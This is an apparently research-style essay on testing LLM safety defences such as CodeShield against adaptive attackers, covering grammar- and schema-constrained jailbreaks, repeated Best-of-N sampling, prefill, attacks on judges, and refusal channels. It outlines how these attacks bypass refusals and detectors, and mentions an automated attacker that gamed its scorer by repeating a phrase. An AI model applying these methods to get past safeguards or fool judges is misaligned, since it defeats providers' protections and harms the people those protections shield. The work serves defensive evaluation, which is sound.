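ProAct loses almost all its value once the attacker's judge can spot a fake success, because the attack then continues as it would after a refusal. HoneyTrap no longer wastes the attacker's time. CodeShield loses less, because its decoy programs are harmless even when the attacker recognises them. But an attacker who can easily recognise decoys can also discard them and ask again. Under the grammar, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still produced code that fulfilled the request 2.78% of the time. If that chance were the same for every request and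 every attempt, twenty attempts would produce at least one working program about 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the defence's failures are likely to cluster on certain requests. On the others, an attacker could ask many times and get only harmless programs.

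## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

Most of the figures for CodeShield come from an attacker who switched on an ordinary Python grammar and kept the first answer. A low ASR against that attacker might mean that the defence is strong, or only that the attack was weak. To find out which, researchers use an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence and revised in response to it. They began to insist on such attacks after many defences for image classifiers failed.

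### How defences for image classifiers fell

The usual attack on an image classifier follows a gradient, a calculation of how each small change to the image would affect the classifier's error. A defence can stop this attack by making the calculation useless, even though images that fool the classifier still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine defences from one leading conference relied on this effect. Attacks built to work around the broken gradients got past all seven.

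Two years later, adaptive attacks had become the accepted standard, and people who proposed a defence usually tried one themselves, with little benefit. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose designers had attempted such tests. Designers know their own defences best, but they have presumably already fixed every weakness they thought of. Some attack strategies worked on several defences, but none would have worked on all thirteen. The paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning to each defence.

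A few defences have lasted. In adversarial training, the classifier learns from new attack images generated throughout training. Other methods come with a mathematical guarantee. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training scales poorly to large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack, and makes the classifier worse on ordinary images, and that the guarantees typically cover only changes smaller than the ones people fail to notice.

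### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on language models then repeated the mistake. Designers tested their defences on fixed lists of old attack prompts, or ran a generic attack algorithm with little compute. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, most with a reported ASR near zero, using methods tuned to each one. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks, where the user wants harmful output, and others to stop prompt injection, where text the model reads while working, such as an email, contains instructions from somebody else.

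| Kind of defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching 95% or more, RPO 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| A separate detector | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| A hidden test that the attacker supposedly can't see | MELON 95%, DataSentinel bypassed in every case |

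There were four kinds of attack. The first follows gradients, the second trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and the third uses a language model to mutate the best attempts so far. In the fourth, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. All four repeat the same loop of proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping what worked and trying a variation.

People did best. In 29 scenarios that both people and the automated breeding method attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the breeding method succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people because it sets the combined results of a group against a single run of the breeding method. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the breeding method.

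Some defences helped more than others. Under the automated search, the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini fell from 75% with no defence to 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed from 72% to 54%. A detector that blocks many ordinary tasks will also block some attacks, so a test has to measure both attack success and ordinary task completion.

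MELON runs the model a second time with a dummy task and looks for suspicious actions that appear in both runs. Giving the attacking model a full description of this defence raised the search's success rate from 76% to 95%.

None of the twelve defences was designed for output constraints, so the figures in the table don't predict how well CodeShield would perform. The number of queries the attacks needed is more informative. The automated search allowed up to 800 queries per scenario, and the median successful attack needed at least 13 for every combination of model and defence. A search that stopped after ten queries would have missed at least half of the successful attacks.

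### DataSentinel and the limits of training against an opponent

DataSentinel ought to have been the hardest of the twelve defences to break, because its designers had treated the problem as a game from the start. It gives a detecting model a secret key, tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, and then supplies the text being checked. The text is presumably clean if the model repeats the key; otherwise, something in the text has probably diverted the model.

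*DataSentinel* (2025) treats training its detector as a minimax problem, in which the goal is the detector with the best worst-case performance. An inner step searches for malicious text that the detector would miss, and an outer step adjusts the detector to catch it. Training alternates between the two steps because the problem is hard to solve exactly. In the paper's own tests, which included three adaptive attacks, the detector missed at most 7% of malicious texts and hardly ever raised a false alarm.

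The attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning got past the detector in every case. They gave the protected model one task, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and the attacker had to make it do another, such as detecting spam, without setting off the detector. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The successful texts redefined the model's original task instead of telling the model to abandon it, which is much harder to spot.

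*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) found a flaw in the basic design. The detecting model reads the secret instruction and the suspicious text together, so the text can refer to the instruction even though the attacker has never seen it. The text can in effect tell the model to behave well if it is being checked.

The inner step of the training search apparently never found attacks of these kinds, so the outer step never trained the model to resist them. A developer who trained a model against a program that automatically tightens grammars would have the same problem, because the model would learn to handle only the rules that program writes.

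DataSentinel also shows that stopping a test too early can make a defence seem to hold. At first the attacker proposed simple texts that failed and earned uniformly low scores. Partway through training it found a few that had some success and refined them, and its score rose sharply.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

Some newer defences against prompt injection leave the model unchanged and control what it is allowed to do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises their designers for going back to testing against fixed lists of attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks, using an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked the secrets it was guarding.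 Only a check on the finished output prevented every leak, over 15,000 attacks, though a known secret is much easier to recognise than harmful code.

The larger change is that AI agents can now design the attacks. Tramèr and colleagues thought in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, and in 2025 human attackers still did better than automated ones. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI research agents that, by themselves, invented attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods on tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection. These attacks need access to the model's weights, which an attacker has if the developer publishes them. The paper proposes that any new defence should at least have to withstand attacks by such agents.

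OpenAI went further with GPT-Red, an attacking model that learned by playing against a varied population of defending models that were also training. The variety matters because an attacker that practises on one defender may learn only that defender's quirks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report that it reliably breaks the company's past models up to GPT-5.5 and finds more successful attacks than human testers. It also succeeds against defenders and in settings that were absent from its training. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, but there is no obvious reason the same approach couldn't produce a model that is expert at writing output constraints.

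### CodeShield's ten rounds

In the ten-round tightening test by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had information about the honeypot code. It revised the grammar after each answer, up to ten times per malicious request, and only the answer from the last round counted.

The table gives the ASR and then the MR, in per cent, for the three models after CodeShield training.

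| Model | Requests | No grammar | Ordinary grammar | After tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | RMCBench | 1.13 / 0.55 | 7.69 / 4.40 | 6.04 / 0.16 |
| | MalwareBench | 3.02 / 1.04 | 3.44 / 1.15 | 4.39 / 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMCBench | 23.63 / 10.26 | 7.88 / 3.11 | 12.64 / 7.32 |
| | MalwareBench | 21.56 / 6.98 | 3.33 / 0.62 | 8.61 / 1.09 |
| LLaMA3-8B | RMCBench | 4.95 / 1.83 | 6.04 / 3.66 | 10.80 / 2.38 |
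| | MalwareBench | 4.69 / 1.56 | 9.69 / 3.02 | 8.79 / 4.21 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as little increase. That is fair for the averages over the six rows, where the ASR rose from 6.3% to 8.5% and the MR stayed at 2.7%, but it understates the change for Qwen2.5-7B. On MalwareBench, that model's ASR rose from 3.33% to 8.61%, or from about 11 requests in 320 to about 28, which is hard to attribute to chance. Its MR on RMCBench more than doubled.

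Each of the two falls in ASR amounts to only about three requests, so neither is very informative. The drop in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's MR on RMCBench is more interesting. Under the ordinary grammar, about eight requests in 182 produced code that did what was asked, and after tightening fewer than one did. The revised grammars seem to have excluded things that working malware needs, as Zhang and colleagues say they should. But the drop also confirms that the search was weak, since the attacker could have gone back to the ordinary grammar.

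Counting only the last round makes this worse. Each request got eleven answers, one under the original grammar and ten under revised ones, and an attacker needs only one harmful answer. If a harmful program turned up in round four and a harmless one in round ten, the test recorded a failed attack. The description allows for fewer than ten rounds, but the attacker probably didn't stop at the first success, because then the ASR should hardly ever have fallen. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer must be at least as high as the last-round figure and could be several times higher.

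Three runs on MalwareBench produce 960 answers. All six figures for the ordinary grammar correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 960, but none of the six figures after tightening does. Perhaps some revised grammars failed to compile and those attempts were left out of the count. If so, it would help to know how many failed, since a different attacker might have repaired those grammars.

The test also let the attacker only tighten the grammar. For Qwen2.5-7B, ten rounds raised the ASR to 12.64% and 8.61%, whereas switching the grammar off would have given 23.63% and 21.56%. If the attacker chooses the best of the three settings in each row, the average ASR is 13.0%, about 1.5 times the 8.5% from tightening alone.

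The attacker also treated each request separately, reacting to the latest answer without learning from earlier requests. CodeShield's harmless snippets come from a public collection, and Zhang and colleagues have released the training code, so a serious attacker could study honeypot code in bulk and look for shared features before writing any rules. The attacker in this test only excluded features and never required any.

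Finally, the three models have seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. Larger models might learn the preference for harmless code more reliably, but they would also write better malware whenever the defence failed. The experiment gives no evidence about either effect.

Despite these faults, the test supports the claim that varied harmless outputs are harder to exclude than a fixed one. A single rule stopped GPT-5 from falling back on `pass`, while ten rounds of similar rules did not stop CodeShield from producing harmless outputs. The test can't be used to estimate how well the defence would hold up against a competent, patient attacker.

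### Asking more than once

Patience alone can do a lot. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

$$
1 - (1-p)^N
$$

If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. A model with a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 5% may therefore give nearly every attacker what they want within an hour.

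The 92% is really an upper limit, though, because requests differ. An ASR of 5% could mean that every request works one time in twenty, or that one request in twenty works every time and the others never do. In the second case, 50 tries achieve no more than one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the differences with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The expected share of requests that succeed at least once in N tries is then

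$$
1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}
$$

where Γ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The smaller α is, the more requests have almost no chance of succeeding, and the less repetition helps. All four rows below have the same ASR on a single try.

| How the chance of success varies between requests | 1 try | 50 tries | 500 tries |
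|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5% | 92% | 100% |
| Moderately (α = 0.5, β = 9.5) | 5% | 60% | 87% |
| Strongly (α = 0.1, β = 1.9) | 5% | 30% | 44% |
| One request in twenty always works, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A single-try ASR can't distinguish these cases, and the difference matters a lot to developers. It doesn't take many tries to find out which one applies. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the ASR after 1,000, and were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with more tries. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini was weaker than another on the first try but stronger by the fifteenth.

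The best-known experiment on repetition is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). It sends the same harmful request again and again with random changes to its spelling and capitals, until something works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of plain requests on a single try. With random changes, the ASR was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. The curve keeps rising but flattens, as it should if some requests are much harder than others. Hughes and colleagues fitted it with a power law,

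$$
-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}
$$

and could predict the result of 10,000 text attempts from the first 1,000 to within 4.4 points on average.

After 500 tries, the attack success rate (ASR) on three leading models was 3.5 to 22 times as high with random changes to the prompt as with the same wording each time. The changes seem to work by adding variety, not by producing particularly powerful misspellings. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

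Whether tries are independent depends on the defence too. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the CodeShield team) made 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests to Gemma-2-9B, disguising each request as a piece of code to complete. With LlamaGuard, a separate classifier that screens the request, 95.6% of tries failed. With SAGE, which asks the model to assess the request before answering, 99.8% failed. However, 12 of the 100 requests got past SAGE at least once, compared with 10 for LlamaGuard.

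If repeated tries were independent, the predicted figure would be 18 for SAGE, close to the actual 12, and 99 for LlamaGuard. LlamaGuard is a classifier that gives the same verdict every time it reads the same text, so a request it blocks once stays blocked. SAGE has the model decide anew on each try, so the decision may eventually change. CodeShield is similar to SAGE because the model chooses between harmless and harmful code each time it samples an answer.

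The same team found a flaw in its early results. It had run the model with an unchanging prompt at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, so all hundred tries gave the same answer. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends counting the distinct answers to each request. In the corrected experiments, between 97% and 100% of the answers were distinct.

### Attacks in combination

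Attacks that usually fail on their own may succeed when combined. In *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a prompt attack against Circuit Breakers succeeded 6% of the time and a schema attack 32%, but the two together succeeded 78% of the time. The test covered only 50 requests and one eight-billion-parameter model, but the increase is too large to be explained by sampling error.

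SAGE failed in the same way on Llama-3.1-8B. Disguising requests as code succeeded on 4.7% of single tries, and a hundred tries with random misspellings succeeded on 3% of requests, so either test alone would have made SAGE look sound. But a hundred tries at the disguised requests succeeded on 67% of them.

Circuit Breakers trains a model to divert its internal activity when that activity starts to look harmful. Attack success rates against it vary widely. Besides the 6%, 32% and 78% already mentioned, Hughes and colleagues got 52% from 10,000 misspelled tries, and Nasr and colleagues got 100% from a trained attacker. The requests and judges differed, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a defence's attack success rate depends on the attacker, and the highest rate is the one that matters.

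CodeShield's evaluation tested a grammar combined with undisguised requests, but not a grammar combined with a disguised prompt. This is probably the evaluation's most important gap, because CodeShield teaches the model to prefer harmless code when it recognises a request as malicious, and a disguise works by preventing that recognition.

### When the judge is wrong

All these rates depend on a judge, and the lower the rate, the more the judge's mistakes matter. The judge in the CodeShield experiments agreed with a human 87% of the time on ASR and 85% on MR. High agreement doesn't show that a judge can detect rare harmful answers, because if 5% of answers are harmful, a judge that called everything harmless would agree with a human 95% of the time.

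Precision and recall are more useful. Precision is the share of answers marked harmful that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) measured both on 596 answers that people had labelled. A classifier built for this task had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.97. Three general-purpose language models had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

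To see what that could do, take 1,000 answers of which 150 are harmful, and a judge with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3. It marks 50 answers as harmful, 45 of them rightly. The reported ASR is 5% when the truth is 15%, and the judge still agrees with a human on 89% of answers. In general,

$$
\text{true rate} = \text{measured rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}
$$

Nothing suggests that the judge in the CodeShield test was this bad, but the published agreement rates don't rule it out. The true rates under CodeShield are therefore quite uncertain and could be higher or lower than reported.

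Repeating a request makes at least one false alarm more likely. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag at least one of 50 such answers about 39% of the time, so a model that gives only harmless answers could get an ASR of 39%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B 50 undisguised harmful requests, 100 times each. Every request succeeded when they counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. When a language model judged the answers using a detailed scoring guide, 50% of the requests succeeded. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic.

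*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case where Best-of-N appeared to be the strongest attack but became the weakest after correcting for the judge's precision. It recommends collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first. Correcting for precision alone can only lower the ASR. In the example with 150 harmful answers, it would lower the ASR from 5% to 4.5%, further from the true rate.

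Harmful answers also differ in how harmful they are. When *Depth, Not Breadth* counted only answers with specific, usable details, the number of requests that broke SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67 to 24. The MR serves a similar purpose for malicious code, but running the program in isolation would be even better.

Judges can also be attacked. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, putting a one-sentence refusal before a harmful answer reversed the verdicts of language-model judges between 39% and 88% of the time. A model that learned to write a refusal in a comment and then continue with the malware might therefore score very well. Nasr and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their automated attacker learned to earn high scores by repeating a phrase, and they checked every successful attack by hand.

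### A test that would be convincing

No experiment can prove that a defence is safe. Nasr and colleagues rightly say that an evaluation should show that evaluators tried as hard as possible to break the defence and failed. For a defence like CodeShield, that would mean roughly the following.

1. Fix the defence before the test begins, and give the attackers everything: weights, training data, code and a description of how it works. Anything they can't have, such as a secret prompt, should be something the developer can really keep secret in use.

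2. Check that the attackers are any good. Train a second copy of the model to give one fixed harmless program, and a third to give only refusals, and set the attackers on these as well. If they can't break the copy with one template in a few rounds, their failure against CodeShield means nothing. This comparison would also show how much of the protection comes from variety.

3. Let the attackers choose the setting. They should be free to use no grammar, an ordinary one, one that excludes harmless answers or one that requires features of harmful code, and to combine any of these with a disguised prompt or a fixed opening. Compare the harmless answers across requests, so that the attackers can look for common features.

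4. Use several kinds of attacker. One should be a model trained against this defence for long enough that its score has stopped improving, with several fresh starts in case a run gets stuck. Another should be a group of paid people with experience of jailbreaks and of formal grammars, which is a rare combination. The designers should try too, but people with no stake in the result should have the last go.

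5. Allow at least 100 tries per request, and 1,000 on a smaller set. Count a request as broken if any try works, in any setting, and keep the best grammar found so far so that extra rounds can't hurt. Report the results after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries, with the number of distinct answers. Give every defence under comparison the same budget, including the computing that went into preparing the attack.

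6. Have people check every apparent success, and run the code in isolation where that is safe. Then have them check a random sample of the answers that the judge called harmless, because only that sample can reveal a low recall. A few hundred would do for a first estimate, but they should come from this test and not from an easier one.

7. Measure the cost to honest users under the same settings. For CodeShield this means giving the model legitimate security work, such as a port scanner for one's own network, with the grammar on and off, and counting how often it returns unrelated code.

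8. Publish the number of requests broken and the uncertainty, not just a percentage. Even if none of 320 requests succeeds, the true rate for similar requests could still be as high as 0.9% at the usual 95% confidence level. Keep some requests back until the end, so that nobody can tune the defence to them, and release the model so that other people can carry on trying.

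## Letting the model refuse outside the constraint

CodeShield is designed on the assumption that the model must answer within the user's constraint. A provider that runs the decoding software can drop this assumption and let the model refuse regardless of the required format. To allow this, the provider needs a refusal channel, which is a way for the model to signal refusal outside the user's constraint.

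### How the game changes

Let r be a refusal signal that the software never masks. The chance of harm under a constraint C is then

$$
h = \frac{\pi(H \cap C)}{\pi(H \cap C) + \pi(S \cap C) + \pi(r)}
$$

Because the refusal r is allowed under every constraint, the developer no longer needs to ensure that there are enough harmless outputs under each one separately. If r is at least 99 times as probable as all the harmful outputs put together, the chance of harm is at most 1% under every constraint. This holds even for a constraint that otherwise allows only harmful text, where training alone could not prevent harm.

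In an earlier example, a model refused a malware request with probability 0.97 and began its answer with code with probability 0.02. Nine in ten of its programs were harmful. The table shows the share of harmful answers under a grammar that excludes prose and comments, assuming all the probability of a prose refusal moves to r.

| Probability of refusal in free text | Harm without a refusal channel | Harm with one |
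|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 90% | 1.8% |
| 0.9997 | 90% | 0.018% |

With the channel, stronger refusal training lowers harm under the grammar a hundredfold, as it does in free text. An attacker could still ask repeatedly, but in the first row this would take about 55 attempts per harmful program, and the provider would see all the refusals.

Real models may not use the channel so reliably. In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-MoE's probability of refusing a harmful request was close to 100% for a plain request and fell by about half when they asked for JSON. A developer would therefore probably have to train the model to use the signal while it writes in constrained formats, rather than assume that refusals carry over.

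Even a perfect refusal channel would only reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to that of a plain request. For the five API models in the CodeSpear experiments, the average ASR would fall from 67% to about 22%. This is a large improvement, but the models would still have every weakness they already had in free text, including vulnerability to disguised requests.

### Designs and what they cost

The response can have a separate place to indicate a refusal. When a model refuses under a schema, OpenAI's API returns a value called `refusal`, which OpenAI tells developers to check for before reading the answer. Anthropic instead uses the stop reason, a short code in every response that indicates why generation ended. After a refusal the code is `refusal`, and Anthropic warns that the text may not match the schema, because the refusal takes precedence.

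Software that expects valid output on every call will break at this point unless its programmer planned for refusals. As Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains, a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a monitoring tool that counts only errors will miss it. In a batch job, a refused request is marked as succeeded. The program also has to remove or rephrase the refused message before it continues the conversation, or further refusals will follow.

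In return, an honest user learns that the model declined. Anthropic's response includes a policy area, such as cyber harm, and a one-sentence explanation. The security engineer whose tool received a temperature converter would have known at once that the model had refused her request. She might still get her program, since Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* notes that when one Claude model declines a request, another will usually answer it.

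A separate field only gives a refusal somewhere to go, though. Something still has to produce the refusal while the mask is on.

One way is to add a refusal branch to every grammar that a user submits. The software then accepts any text that fits the user's grammar and, as an alternative, a refusal:

$$
L(G') = L(G) \cup R
$$

How well this works depends on how the provider defines R. If R contains all prose, the constraint becomes nearly useless, because the model can surround its code with chat again. If R contains one fixed marker, the constraint still guarantees a tightly limited output format, but the developer has to train the model to use the marker. As a compromise, R could allow known refusal openings, drawn from lists like those that Howard and colleagues compiled. This should let most existing refusals through without retraining. The server could then discard the rest of the text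 and send a standard signal in its place.

However, an answer's opening words don't always show whether it is a refusal. A shop might use a schema to draft letters to customers, and a good letter about a late parcel may well start with "I'm sorry". The software would have to tell this apart from a refusal, which is easy with a dedicated marker and error-prone without one. The shop's programmer is then guaranteed only that each answer either fits the schema or carries a refusal marker, so the program also needs code to handle refusals.

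Developers can already write such a branch themselves. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values or a specific sentence when the input does not suit the task. This helps an honest developer whose users send unsuitable requests. But an attacker who writes the schema will leave the branch out, so the provider must add it if it is to work as a defence.

A third design would give the model refusal tokens that no grammar may mask. Under a grammar, the software normally masks the token that ends an answer until the text is complete. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that this undermines defences that teach a model to stop when its text turns harmful, since the model cannot stop and can at best continue badly. They suggest refusal tokens only as a direction for future work.

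The model can use such a token at any point, so it can still refuse if the harm becomes apparent only in the fortieth line of a program, when a branch at the start of the grammar no longer helps. However, the receiving software then gets an incomplete answer, which usually will not parse. Careful programmers already handle this case, because both OpenAI and Anthropic cut off answers that reach a length limit. But if the provider sends text to the user as the model writes it, the user keeps whatever the model wrote before it stopped.

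A token that is always available also has many chances to appear by accident. If the model gives it a probability of one in 100,000 at each step of an innocent program, about 2% of programs with 2,000 tokens will end in a false refusal. Masking can make this worse. Suppose the grammar's valid tokens have a combined probability of only 1% at some step, because most of the probability is on starting a friendly introduction, and the refusal token has 0.1%. After rescaling, the refusal token has about 9%. Developers would have to train the model to avoid these false refusals, using ordinary requests in unusual formats.

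The remaining option is for the model, or a program that reads its internal activity, to decide whether to answer before constrained decoding starts. The software then applies the grammar only if the decision is yes. The information needed for this decision seems to exist by then, since the classifier that Howard and colleagues trained could predict which prompts a model would refuse before the model had written a word.

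Developers can give Anthropic's models tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a search or a database query, and can require the inputs to follow a strict schema. They could formerly also force a call, so that the model had to produce those inputs whatever the request. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, these models reject forced calls. The guide tells developers to name the tool in their instructions and let the model decide whether to call it. Claude can therefore decline in ordinary prose, and the schema applies only after it has chosen to call the tool.

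Developers can no longer be sure that the model will make a call. A program that used a forced call to get a summary in a fixed format must now handle an occasional conversational reply to an innocent request. The model also decides at the start, before it can take account of what it goes on to write, so this approach would work best together with a stop token.

### What the providers document

For JSON schemas, OpenAI and Anthropic both document a refusal that can override the format, but it is less clear which part of the system refuses. Anthropic says that when Claude refuses under a schema, the stop reason is `refusal`. However, *Handle streaming refusals* associates that stop reason with classifiers that check the text during generation, and lists Claude's own refusals as standard text, which a schema excludes. Perhaps Anthropic's software converts Claude's refusals when a schema is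 active, or perhaps only the classifiers refuse in that case. OpenAI's account is also unclear, because it attributes refusals to the model in one place and to "the OpenAI safety system" in another.

The earlier arithmetic depends on whether the model or a classifier produces the signal. If the model does, every improvement in refusal training carries over to constrained output, but if a classifier does, its accuracy limits the protection under a schema.

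Google Cloud's documentation lists stop reasons for Gemini, including `SAFETY`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` and `BLOCKLIST`, the last for text containing a term from a configured list. If filters block an answer during streaming, the content field is empty. Blocked content isn't quite the same as a model declining a request, but a program can use these codes in much the same way as a refusal signal.

Custom grammars mainly concern OpenAI, because Anthropic and Google document structured outputs in terms of schemas. An OpenAI grammar applies only to the text that the model sends to a custom tool. OpenAI's documentation of these grammars doesn't describe a refusal value like the one for schemas. By default the model decides whether to call a tool, so it can decline in an ordinary message, which the grammar doesn't constrain. But developers can require a tool call, which would remove this option.

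This may help explain why a Python grammar raised GPT-5's ASR in the CodeSpear experiments. If the model had been free to decline outside the grammar and had done so as often as usual, its ASR should have stayed close to the rate for plain requests. A forced tool call would explain both the higher ASR and GPT-5's tendency to return `pass`, since the model would have had no other way to decline. It is also possible that GPT-5 could have declined outside the grammar but called the tool anyway, in which case having the option didn't help. A provider could easily find out by running the same requests with the tool call forced and then optional.

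A refusal channel does not guarantee that the model will use it. OpenAI described the refusal value when it launched schemas in August 2024, a year before GPT-5 came out, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues still attacked GPT-5 successfully through JSON schemas. Averaged over five sets of harmful requests, the stronger of their two attacks had an attack success rate of 94.3% to 99.5% on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B.

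The likely reason is that a refusal channel only restores a refusal that the model would have given if the format had allowed it, whereas under this attack the model does not recognise the request as harmful until it is well into an answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reported the weakness to OpenAI and Google in early 2025, and they warn readers on their project page not to assume that any particular service has fixed it.

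### Restricting the constraints themselves

Providers can also limit what users may demand, most clearly with prefill. Anthropic once recommended prefill but now rejects it, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to use written instructions instead. OpenAI never offered it. Kien Do, a developer at the security company TrendAI, quotes an OpenAI engineer who called prefill "super nice for prompt engineering" but said it got around some of OpenAI's safety training.

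Do tested how well blocking prefill works, with 420 attempts per model. Three models were on services that rejected prefill, and no attempt on them succeeded. Every model that accepted it produced some harmful output or leaked its hidden instructions, at rates between 0.5% and 15.7%. Prefill usually failed on the models of the time even when it was accepted, but a simple check on the order of messages reduced its success rate to zero.

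Blocking prefill on one service doesn't protect the same model elsewhere. OpenAI's own API rejected prefill for GPT-4o, but Microsoft's Azure let Do use it on the same model. Amazon's Bedrock rejected it for Llama-3.1-8B, but anyone can download that model.

Limits on grammars are less useful. Anthropic bans schemas that refer to themselves, so a user cannot describe the unlimited nesting that most programming languages require. Anthropic also excludes some regular-expression features, allows at most 24 optional fields across all the strict schemas in a request, and allows at most 16 fields that can hold more than one type of value. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields in a schema and up to ten levels of nesting.

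Any safety benefit of these engineering limits is a side effect. They make elaborate constraints harder to use, which may slow an attacker who repeatedly tightens a grammar. They did not prevent the simplest attack, since OpenAI's API accepted a Python grammar for GPT-5 in the CodeSpear experiments. A limit strict enough to exclude programming languages would stop that attack, but it would also prevent people from using the feature to get valid code.

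A provider can be more selective by having a classifier or another language model inspect each schema and reject suspicious ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this against both of their attacks. It cut the simpler attack's average success rate from 95.8% to 7.9%, but barely reduced the stronger attack's. On the four leading models, the stronger attack still succeeded between 92.7% and 97.8% of the time, less than two percentage points below the rates without inspection.

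They then had the inspector read the prompt and the schema together.

| Inspector | Share of stronger attacks caught, schema only | Share caught, prompt and schema |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1.7% | 28.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 8.1% | 24.2% |

The paper's headline attack success rate under a joint check, 75.8%, is the share of attacks that GPT-4o missed. This is accurate only if every attack would have succeeded without the check. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 99.2% did, which would lower the rate only slightly, to 75.2%. A variant of the attack reduced the share that GPT-4o caught to 5.3%.

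GPT-4o was an old model by the end of 2026, and a current one might be much better at auditing schemas. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that modern schemas are too dense for language models to audit reliably. That may be true of the inspectors they used, but it need not be true of later models. A stronger inspector would cost more, though, and would have to run on every request, even though nearly all requests are harmless.

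Inspecting grammars more carefully would not help against CodeSpear, because an ordinary Python grammar contains nothing suspicious. The harmful part is the request, which is in plain sight, so a check on the prompt has a good chance of catching it. A refusal channel should also work well, because the model usually recognises such requests. Schema inspection is useful when the prompt looks innocent but the constraint looks suspicious. The joint check was meant for attacks that neither the prompt check nor schema inspection would catch alone, and it is the weakest of these measures so far.

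Inspecting schemas and rejecting bad ones can also protect a provider's own customers, because in many agent systems the schema comes from a third party, such as the maker of a tool that the agent calls. The project page gives a malicious tool as an example of how an attacker other than the user could supply the constraint. Some provider checks may already respond to what a schema requests. Anthropic warns that a field asking for Claude's step-by-step reasoning can lead to a refusal, although the purpose there is to keep the reasoning private.

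### When the user runs the model

All of these measures depend on software that the provider controls. Someone who downloads the weights chooses the inference engine and can edit it. They can mask a refusal token that no grammar is supposed to mask, delete a refusal branch, skip the inspection and prefill any opening. vLLM, Ollama and TGI, three programs for running models locally, accept prefill by default, according to Do.

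CodeShield relies on training alone partly for this reason. The other reason Zhang and colleagues give is delay, but a refusal channel adds almost none, because it only lets the model pick one extra token.

Whoever runs the software decides whether a model has a refusal channel, even when the weights are public. Fireworks AI, for example, hosts GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published, and can offer a refusal channel just as OpenAI can. If popular engines left a refusal signal unmasked by default, many companies that host open models would get this channel without any effort. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of XGrammar, the grammar software that several engines use, and the maintainers acknowledged it. XGrammar can already mix free text with constrained parts, so the change would not require a new kind of mechanism.

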